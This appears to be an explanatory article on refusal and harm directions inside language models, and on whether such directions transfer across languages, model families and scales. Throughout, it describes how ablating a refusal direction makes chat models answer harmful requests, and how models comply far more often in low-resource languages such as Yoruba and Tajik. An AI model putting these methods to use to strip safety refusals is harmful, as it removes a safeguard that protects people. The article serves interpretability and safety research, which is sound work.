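# Transfer of harm and refusal directions across languages, model families and scales

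## What are harm and refusal directions, and what counts as transfer?

Harm directions and refusal directions are patterns in a language model's internal activations. A harm direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. Adding a refusal direction to the activations, or removing it, changes whether the model refuses. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups reported that a direction found in one language or model often works in another. Researchers usually call this transfer, but the term covers several rather different findings.

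Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with roughly two billion adjustable parameters, has 26 layers, and each of its activations has 2,304 numbers. Each layer takes as input the running sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed, then adds its own contribution. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation in Gemma 2 2B can also be treated as a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, so we can measure distances and angles between activations. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the input or the model's behaviour varies.

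Developers train a chat model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. It learns to refuse during post-training, when developers use example conversations and ratings of its replies to turn it into an assistant. A representation of harm could therefore come from the pretraining text, while the tendency to refuse comes from each developer's post-training.

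### Estimating a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts H and a set of harmless prompts S through the model, records the activation x at the same layer and the same place in each prompt, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} x(q)$$

Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have only two numbers each. Three harmful prompts give (5, 4), (6, 5) and (4, 6), and three harmless ones give (1, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 1). The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6).

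A prompt's score along this direction is the projection of its activation onto the unit vector, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The harmful prompts score 6.4, 7.8 and 6.8, and the harmless ones score 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2. The midpoint between the two groups' mean scores is 4.5. A new prompt with activation (4, 4) scores 5.6, so it falls on the harmful side.

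The same arithmetic describes the field's two main interventions, ablation and steering. Ablation removes the component of an activation along the direction. For the new prompt, this leaves (−0.48, 0.64), which scores zero. Steering adds the direction to an activation. Adding (4, 3) to a harmless prompt at (1, 2) moves it to (5, 5), the middle of the harmful cluster. Researchers use both interventions to test whether changing the activation changes the model's behaviour.

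Researchers also commonly use probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear, trained on labelled activations to predict a property from them. The weights of a linear probe also form a direction, though often a different one from the difference in means. A standard measure for either direction is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example (here a harmful prompt) scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.0. The toy direction has an AUROC of 1.0 because every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one.

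### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Most later work builds on a result by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and chose one of these differences as the refusal direction. They then ran two tests on new prompts.

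In the first test, they ablated the direction while the models answered 100 harmful instructions. Refusals nearly vanished. The refusal rate of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, fell from 95% to 1%. If the direction were merely correlated with refusal, removing it should have changed little. In the second test, they added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. So refusal in these models depends on the direction, and adding it is enough to cause refusal.

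It is less certain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and allow that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Later experiments examined whether harm and refusal have separate directions. Arditi and colleagues also found that in base models, harmful and harmless instructions already differ along the direction taken from the matching chat model. Post-training may therefore have attached refusal to a distinction that the model had already learned in pretraining.

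*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) casts doubt on the word "single" in the 2024 paper's title. It reports finding, in every model tested, cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every vector controls refusal. These regions have up to five dimensions. The 2024 direction works, but so do nearby directions, which complicates any claim that two languages or two models share "the" refusal direction.

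### Four senses of "the same direction"

The weakest claim about two directions is that they separate the same prompts, because even perpendicular directions can do this. In the toy model, the horizontal axis alone sorts the six prompts perfectly (4, 5 and 6 against 0, 1 and 2), and so does the vertical axis (4, 5 and 6 against 1, 2 and 3). The same happens in real models. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of a country that does not exist. They built two directions by different methods, and both separated real from invented entities almost without error, although the angle between them was about 83 degrees.

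Separation can also be an artefact of having many dimensions and few prompts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive in China, in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The probes reached 100% accuracy on their training prompts, but they did so even when Frank shuffled the labels at random, so that accuracy was uninformative. On topics the probes had not seen, which is a fairer test, accuracy at the best layer was between 94% and 100% across eight models with the true labels and about 50% with shuffled ones. Transfer experiments partly guard against this problem, because a probe that learned from English prompts and succeeds on Thai ones has been tested on unseen material.

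A second sense is geometric: the two directions are parallel, or nearly so. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For example, the direction (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with (3, 4) and 0 with (−3, 4). In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. Galeone and colleagues put the typical chance value at 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so their two detectors, with a cosine of 0.11, are more aligned than chance but far from parallel. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. A cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space of that size, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and three quarters of each vector's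 squared length is perpendicular to the other vector.

A stronger, causal claim is that adding or removing one direction changes behaviour in the same way as adding or removing the other. Good separation does not guarantee this. Galeone and colleagues hoped that steering with one of their near-perfect detectors, a difference in means, would make the model invent fewer answers, but it invented more. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and steering for directions tied to human values in Llama 3.1 8B. Its probes detected which values a text emphasised with moderate accuracy, but they were almost perpendicular to the directions that shifted the emphasis, with cosines of at most 0.10.

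Two directions can have the same effect without being parallel. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven directions, each from a different kind of request that a model should decline or query, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering with any of the eleven had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Their effects differed under ablation. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Directions that have the same effect when added can therefore have different effects when removed, which is a good reason to run both tests before calling them causally equivalent.

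Even a full causal match does not establish what a direction represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models and five traits, many geometrically distinct vectors shifted behaviour equally well. It concludes that behaviour alone cannot show that a vector represents a particular concept.

In the most demanding sense of transfer, two directions play the same role in the model's processing, meaning that later layers use the same components and the same route to turn them into output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this for refusal vectors obtained by three different methods. For each vector they traced a circuit, a subset of about a tenth of the connections between the model's parts that was enough to reproduce most of the steering effect. Although the vectors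 had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit traced for one vector also reproduced the effect of the others. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than a tenth of the steering effect.

Different directions can also have similar effects. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding either a harm direction or a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless instructions, though the harm direction is much weaker at this in some models. The two directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2, and they have opposite effects on behaviour in another steering test. A researcher who counted only refusals in the first test might have mistaken them for the same direction.

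Each of these four senses claims more about the model's workings than the one before, but a stronger sense does not always imply the weaker ones. If two directions at the same layer of one model are exactly parallel, they are the same intervention apart from strength, so the other senses hold too. Directions that are not parallel can still share effects and circuits while pointing in quite different ways, as the refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues show. A claim of transfer therefore needs to state which test it rests on. A high AUROC in the new setting shows separation. A change in the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, shows causal effect, provided that random directions of the same length do not produce the same change. The target's own direction is a useful second comparison because it indicates how large an effect was possible.

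### Languages, families and sizes

Transfer between languages is technically the simplest case because it takes place inside one model. An English prompt and its German translation pass through the same layers and become points in the same space, so a researcher can take a direction from English prompts and use it unchanged on German ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this across 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They also compared the languages' directions directly by cosine similarity and found them roughly parallel.

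Two separately trained models have no such common frame. Each begins training from its own random numbers, so the hundredth entry of an activation in one need not represent the same thing as the hundredth entry in the other. Suppose a second toy model represents the six prompts exactly as the first does, but rotated by a quarter turn, so that a prompt at (a, b) is now at (−b, a). The clusters have the same shape and are equally far apart, but the difference in means is now (−3, 4), which has a cosine of zero with the first model's (4, 3). If someone uses (4, 3) unchanged in the second model, the harmful and harmless prompts get the same average score, and the direction looks useless. Rotating (4, 3) by the same quarter turn makes it match the second model's direction exactly.

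A failed copy is therefore poor evidence that two models differ in any way that matters. Frank found that directions for politically sensitive content were meaningless in other models, and concluded that each laboratory's training builds its own link between recognising a topic and acting on it. That may be right, but a direct copy would also fail between two models that differed only by a rotation.

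A direction often can't be copied from one model to another because their activations have different dimensions. A direction from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, while one for Llama 3.1 8B needs 4,096. Transfer between such models requires an alignment map, a function that carries activations of one model into the space of the other. Researchers usually fit this map on texts that both models have processed. It makes sense to ask whether the directions are parallel only after the mapping, so the experiment also tests the quality of the map. Models also differ in their number of layers, so the experimenter has to decide which layers correspond.

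All this applies to small and large models of the same family as well as to models from rival companies. Models in one family tend to share a developer, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and much of their training data, so transfer between them is less surprising than transfer between, say, a Llama model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

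## Does such a direction represent harm, the decision to refuse, or the wording of the test prompts?

A difference in means reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts. Harmful prompts ask for something dangerous, but chat models also refuse most of them, and they tend to have similar wording. The resulting direction could therefore represent harm, the decision to refuse, the wording, or some mixture.

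The meaning of a transfer result depends on what the direction represents. If a harm direction found in English works in Thai, the model represents something about harm in the same way in both languages. Transfer of a refusal direction may show only that refusal training has much the same effect everywhere. A direction that tracks phrasing may work on Thai prompts only because they are translations of the English ones.

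### Harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished harm from refusal by comparing activations at two positions in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's request. The second is the end of the chat template, which adds a few tokens after the request to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction at this second position, just before the model starts its reply. They tested three chat models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

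To tell whether each token position encodes harm or refusal, the study used harmful requests that models accept and harmless requests that they refuse, often because of a word like "kill" used in an innocent sense. At the last token of the request, the activations for these prompts grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

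Zhao and colleagues turned this grouping into a harm score for each prompt. At every layer, they took the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation h and the centre of the harmful group, subtracted its similarity to the centre of the harmless group, and averaged the result over all L layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

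A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one. In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had negative scores, and many harmful requests that it accepted had positive scores. So the model often represented a request's harmfulness correctly even when it wrongly refused or complied.

The evidence from Llama 3 and Qwen2 is weaker. Zhao and colleagues also used the score to detect harmful requests that the models had accepted. It flagged 94% of them in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Either those two models represented many of the requests as harmless, or the score is a poor measure of how they represent harm.

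Grouping shows only a correlation, so steering is the more important test. Because both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues built a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering that makes the request seem more harmful should move the model towards "Certainly", while steering that only makes the model more likely to refuse should leave it at "No".

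Qwen2's answers to the question about harm fit this reasoning. With harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for other models and other wordings of the question. This is good evidence that the harm direction represents something like a judgement that the request is harmful, because adding it leads the model to answer that a request is harmful even though "Certainly" is a word of agreement. The refusal direction seems to act closer to the output, affecting whether the reply sounds like a refusal.

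The researchers then fine-tuned models, training them further on a small set of examples, to accept harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests too, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed, even with more training examples. This means that fine-tuning changed how the models responded to harmful requests but left their internal representation of harm largely unchanged.

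A result from Zhao and colleagues complicates the distinction between the two positions. After fine-tuning, they computed a new direction at the end of the template, from accepted harmless requests to harmful requests that the model now also accepted. Adding this direction still caused refusals, only slightly less effectively than before. The model refused neither group, so the difference between them could not have been the final decision to refuse. That position must still carry some information about harm, or about a refusal that was later overridden.

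A second group found the same separation between harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction at the request's last token, and that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction. This extends the result beyond the three models that Zhao and colleagues studied, but the paper doesn't repeat their steering task.

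Harm directions also vary more by type of harm than refusal directions do. Zhao and colleagues computed both for each category in a set of labelled harmful requests. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Steering results also depended on the category of the harm direction. On questions about requests in the hate and violence category, subtracting that category's own harm direction led the model to answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect, but the direction for political campaigning succeeded only 32% of the time, and the average of all the categories' directions succeeded 52% of the time.

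These figures suggest that the model represents different kinds of harm somewhat differently and then maps them to a fairly uniform refusal. A refusal direction estimated from one list of harms should therefore transfer to another list better than a harm direction would. Two research groups comparing harm directions between models may get different results because they used different mixtures of crime, hate speech and self-harm.

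### One direction or several

All the categories in that comparison concern harm, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions and found that those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities. Steering with different directions also produced different styles of refusal. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it was not human, and the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

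*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals for safety reasons. Each type had its own direction. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, and the model's stated reason depended on which one the researchers had added. The increase ranged from large in Llama to small in Gemma. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components that match categories of request.

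Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions have nearly the same effect on how often a model refuses. These are separate networks that re-express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. A small group of features recurred across the eleven kinds of refusal, and a larger group was specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with the refusal features reproduced the increase in refusals, while random sets of features of the same size had much weaker effects.

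Some arithmetic shows how a shared core could produce this pattern. Suppose each refusal direction is an equal mixture of a component c that all kinds of refusal share and a component of its own, u, with all of these perpendicular and of length 1:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(c + u_i)$$

Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5, which is typical of the values Joad and colleagues measured. Suppose also that, in later layers, only the component along c affects whether the model refuses. Adding any of the directions then shifts the activations by 0.71 along c, so all of them cause refusals equally well.

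Ablation works differently. Take a request of kind j whose activation is exactly the direction for its kind. Removing that direction leaves nothing. Removing the direction for another kind, i, leaves

$$r_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_i$$

and the component of this along c is 0.35, half of its original size. That may be enough for the model to keep refusing. A direction averaged over many kinds of refusal would come closer to c itself, because the separate components partly cancel. Its ablation should therefore affect more kinds of refusal, and Joad and colleagues found that it did. A direction from a mixture of all eleven kinds removed 70% to 87% of refusals across their three models, while most of the single-kind directions removed less than 20%.

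However, the effects of steering look nearly identical partly because of a ceiling effect. At the strengths in the main comparison, most directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts above 90%, where they had little room to differ. Joad and colleagues do report the same trade-off at lower strengths. There was also an exception in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%, the level the test had set before steering.

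In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They say a behaviour has steering dimensionality t if adding t directions together is enough to produce it, removing them is enough to suppress it, and using more directions brings little improvement. They tried sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an intervention as successful only if the reply stayed coherent, because gibberish would otherwise count as a non-refusal.

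One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models, and it did not have to be a particular one. Three statistical methods for choosing a direction all gave good control in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama. This fits both the 2024 result of Arditi and colleagues and the later work on cones, since a single direction can be sufficient without being unique.

Refusal in other contexts was harder to control. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found directions for it by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions, and included tests in which the model was instructed to refuse everything. Removing even five of these directions did little to stop the refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it damaged the coherence of the replies. Removing the safety directions also had little effect on these refusals.

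This comparison doesn't establish that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal, because the method changed along with the behaviour. The directions for safety refusal came from differences between prompts, while those for general refusal came from differences between finished replies. A model told to refuse a harmless question is also following an instruction, perhaps by a different mechanism from the one that handles dangerous requests. The result for safety refusal is better supported because it agrees with earlier work on more models.

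Such a direction has a further limit in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal in these models depends on the written reasoning as well as on the activations.

If refusal has such a shared component, a direction from another language or model could have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the local refusal direction and still cause refusals at full strength. Ablation is the stricter test because an imperfect match leaves part of the local direction in place.

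### The wording of the prompts

Harmful and harmless prompts often come from different datasets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, estimates its refusal direction from 450 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 450 in Alpaca, a general set of instructions for training assistants. Different people wrote the two datasets for different purposes, using different vocabulary and sentence patterns, so a classifier could learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm.

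Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found strong signs that probes can learn the wording of prompts instead of whether they are harmful. They trained probes on the activations of seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but classified only 0% to 43% of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar datasets as harmful.

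Those low figures somewhat overstate the failure, because each unfamiliar dataset contained only harmful prompts and accuracy therefore depended on the probe's cut-off as well as its direction. Harmful prompts could still score higher than harmless ones along that direction while both fell below the old cut-off, in which case accuracy would be low but AUROC would be high. The study's further experiments are more informative because they vary the content and form of the prompts separately.

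Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same innocent prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Both versions were harmless, so the probes must have been responding to the original form of the sentences.

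The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained words with dangerous associations, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A simple classifier based only on the words and short phrases in a prompt, without a language model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar datasets, so a probe can do well on them without any concept of harm.

The models may still have a concept of harm. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. But that check used the original datasets, on which word counts also do well, so it doesn't completely rule out the same shortcuts. The safer conclusion is that a probe's high accuracy on familiar data does not establish that it detects harm.

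Maruyama and Pace followed up this work by examining how harm directions develop during training. Their report on the forum LessWrong is exploratory and unreviewed. The site's automated moderation rejected it under a rule against text that a language model has written or edited. That rule concerns the writing, not the experiments, but the results still need more caution than those of Wang, Wei and colleagues, which are the main evidence for surface cues.

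Maruyama and Pace studied Olmo 3 7B, which has saved copies, or checkpoints, available from throughout its training. They used 39 checkpoints, from near the random starting state to the final chat model. At each one, they computed differences in means between Alpaca prompts and seven categories of harmful prompt, including violence, hate speech, financial crime and privacy violation.

On ordinary test prompts, the directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even near initialization, when a network has learned almost nothing about language or harm. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts that use different words. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts to avoid the training vocabulary, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to about 0.6 to 0.8. AUROC on the reworded prompts rose unevenly through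 training and was high again by the post-training checkpoints, which is closer to what we would expect if the model gradually learned to represent harm.

For comparison, a truth direction computed from a dataset of true and false statements started with a much lower AUROC than the harm direction's, and its AUROC rose during pretraining. So not every concept has a near-perfect score at the start, and the harm direction's early score probably reflects the particular datasets used for harm.

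The seven harm directions stayed separate. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence remained fairly close together, while privacy was the clearest outlier, even in the final model. This fits the category differences Zhao and colleagues found in other models. But some of this pattern was already visible at the first checkpoint, so shared vocabulary probably explains part of it.

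Maruyama and Pace also used directions from six checkpoints to steer the final chat model. The earliest directions made its replies incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from later in pretraining changed the refusal rate modestly in the expected way, and directions from post-training had a much stronger effect. These steering results are better evidence than AUROC that pretraining produces something the model can later use to refuse.

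The weaker effect of the pretraining directions has two possible explanations. Harm may have had a weaker or less suitable representation before post-training, or post-training may have rotated the activation space, leaving the old directions slightly misaligned. Maruyama and Pace found that the directions changed markedly when post-training began, but without a map between checkpoints, their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

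Wording can affect a model's behaviour as well as a probe's. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took prompts that eight models had answered and inserted single words that were associated with harm but unrelated to the requests. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Zhang and colleagues combined each of 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each pairing a harmful word with a neutral one. They then subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harmful word, which cancels the effects of the prompt and of simply adding a word. At the end of the template, most harmful words had moved the activation in nearly the same direction. In Qwen3.5 4B, a direction estimated this way gave the expected shift in 95% of tests on prompts and words not used to estimate it. Adding the direction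 raised refusals in all eight models, and subtracting it lowered them.

Position in the prompt mattered here too. At the inserted word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word and had little to do with refusal. The shared component became dominant only at the end of the template, which fits Zhao and colleagues' view that refusal forms there. This is also a reason to be careful with harm directions taken from the last token of a request, because the activation there carries a good deal of information about the token itself.

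A direction can therefore pass a causal test and still respond to individual words. This sensitivity to words may overlap with judgement of harm. In nearly all of the refusals in a related test, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so it may have been responding to a more harmful request than the user had made.

Different models can also respond similarly to individual words. Zhang and colleagues ranked a large vocabulary by how strongly each word shifted each of eight models towards refusal. The ranking for Qwen3.5 4B correlated with those for the other seven models at 0.36 to 0.76. Two models could therefore appear to share a harm direction partly because they react to the same words.

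### Controls for a transfer claim

The first control is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same sentence structure, such as a question about poisoning a neighbour's dog and one about feeding it. The vocabulary still differs in such pairs, so the test should also include harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts without them. Any rewording has to cover both the harmful and the harmless prompts. When Maruyama and Pace used test data in which only the harmless prompts had a new structure, suspiciously high scores returned at early checkpoints. Researchers have also begun to use surface-matched tests in non-transformer models.

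An untrained copy of the model and a word-count classifier make good baselines for detection, because their accuracy doesn't depend on a learned representation of harm. If they reach an accuracy of 0.9, the same accuracy from a transferred direction is not evidence of transfer.

Causal tests should at least include random directions of the same length as controls, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Zhang and colleagues also enlarged random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. The random directions had to be 1.7 to 4.7 times as large to do this, and they still affected refusal less in every model. When a direction is transferred between models, the random directions should pass through the same alignment map as the real one, in case the map sends many different vectors towards refusal.

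One random comparison is not enough to test a harm direction. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels of their harmful and harmless prompts 20 times and recomputed the direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, near chance, but individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints. A single shuffle could have scored high enough to look like a real harm direction, or low enough to make a real direction look better than it was.

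A direction must also work on harm categories that were not used to find it if it is to support a claim about harm in general. A researcher might estimate it from violence, fraud and hate speech, then test it on privacy violations from another dataset. In the steering test by Zhao and colleagues, results dropped from 100% to 32% between categories, which shows how much a test within one category can miss. Translated copies of the original prompts don't provide this kind of test, because they keep the same topics and often the same structure.

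Finally, scores near a ceiling need correction. Let B be the score of a baseline, O the score of the target's own direction and T the score of the transferred one. The share of the possible improvement that transfer achieves is

$$\frac{T - B}{O - B}$$

Suppose that a word-count baseline has an AUROC of 0.90, the target's own direction 0.98 and the transferred direction 0.94. The transferred direction is only 0.04 below the target's own, but it improves on word counts by half as much. If the baseline and the target's own direction score almost the same, the test cannot measure transfer and needs harder prompts. Comparisons of compliance rates across languages have the same problem, because ablation can remove few refusals in a language where the model already seldom refuses.

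## Does a direction found in one language work in others?

A refusal direction found in one safety-aligned language, meaning one in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests, works almost as well in the others. The evidence is weaker for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether models fail to recognise harm in those languages or recognise it and answer anyway.

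### Transfer between safety-aligned languages

The main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who built a dataset called PolyRefuse. They used Google Translate to translate the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 more languages: German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. In each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a direction and kept 572 harmful prompts for testing. To check the translations, they translated the test prompts back into English and compared their meaning with the originals. Similarity scores ranged from 72 out of 100 for Yoruba to 91 for Dutch.

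The study covered models of several sizes from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. WildGuard, an open-source classifier, labeled each reply as a refusal or compliance, after translation into English where necessary.

Without any intervention, compliance varied widely across languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 3.5% in German, but 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B answered 56.6% in Yoruba and at most 7.9% in every other language. Wang and colleagues therefore treat Yoruba as misaligned. Their label "safety-aligned" is rather loose, since it includes Thai, in which Qwen2.5 7B answered 21% of the harmful prompts.

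Wang and colleagues ablated the English direction while the models answered prompts in all 14 languages. Compliance rose sharply in every safety-aligned language and every model. In three models, they also ablated directions from German, Chinese and Thai, and each brought compliance close to 90% or higher in all the safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely. Adding the English, German or Thai direction instead of ablating it reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages.

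Thai and English share neither a script nor a language family, so similar spelling can't explain these results. The directions were roughly parallel, and were most similar near the layers where the researchers extracted them. Within this group of languages, transfer holds in both the geometric and the causal sense.

The English direction still worked in Yoruba, though only partly. Ablating it raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it reduced compliance from 58% to 28%, whereas compliance in most other languages fell to zero. Yoruba worked much less well as a source, with directions computed from Yoruba prompts transferring poorly to most other languages. They transferred somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do.

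If the directions are parallel, it is puzzling that models refuse less often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in how well each model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which they measured with silhouette scores. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group, and b its average distance from the prompts in the other group. Its score is

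$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In the toy model, the harmful prompt at (5, 4) has an a of about 1.8 and a b of about 4.6, so it scores 0.60.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate, was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. The gap was much smaller in Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0.31 in English and 0.28 or 0.29 in the other three languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation is a key reason why harmful requests succeed in languages other than English.

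The scores support this only weakly. Llama's silhouette score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than its score for German, yet the model answered 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Silhouette scores depend on distances across the whole activation space, but refusal may depend on position along only one or a few directions.

In a further, more convincing experiment, the researchers took harmful prompts that models had answered and shifted their activations towards those of harmful prompts that the models had refused. Compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less in all six languages tested. Before the shift, the activations of the answered prompts lay between those of the harmless prompts and those of the refused prompts, so a harmful prompt in German or Korean may succeed because it does not move the activation far enough towards refusal.

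### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages that clearly lacked digital resources, so its poor transfer could have been specific to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik (closely related to Persian) to PolyRefuse and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

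To correct for the ceiling on compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, Ivanova divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A Δ of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, and a Δ of 0 means that it changed nothing.

For example, ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.895. The final rate is comparable to those for German and Thai, but the model had refused only 0.121 of the prompts before ablation. Compliance rose by 0.016, so Δ is 0.016/0.121, or 0.13. The increase may be noise, because Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for compliance after ablation (0.869 to 0.921) includes the starting rate.

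Ablating the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts reduced compliance from 0.879 to 0.722, a fall of about 16 percentage points. The model refused more often without what should have been its refusal direction. Here Δ is −0.157/0.121, or −1.30. Δ can't exceed 1 but can fall far below −1 when the starting compliance rate is high, so −1.30 is not a larger effect than +1.

The table gives compliance after ablation for all 16 pairs that Ivanova tested, with Δ in brackets.

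| Source of the direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
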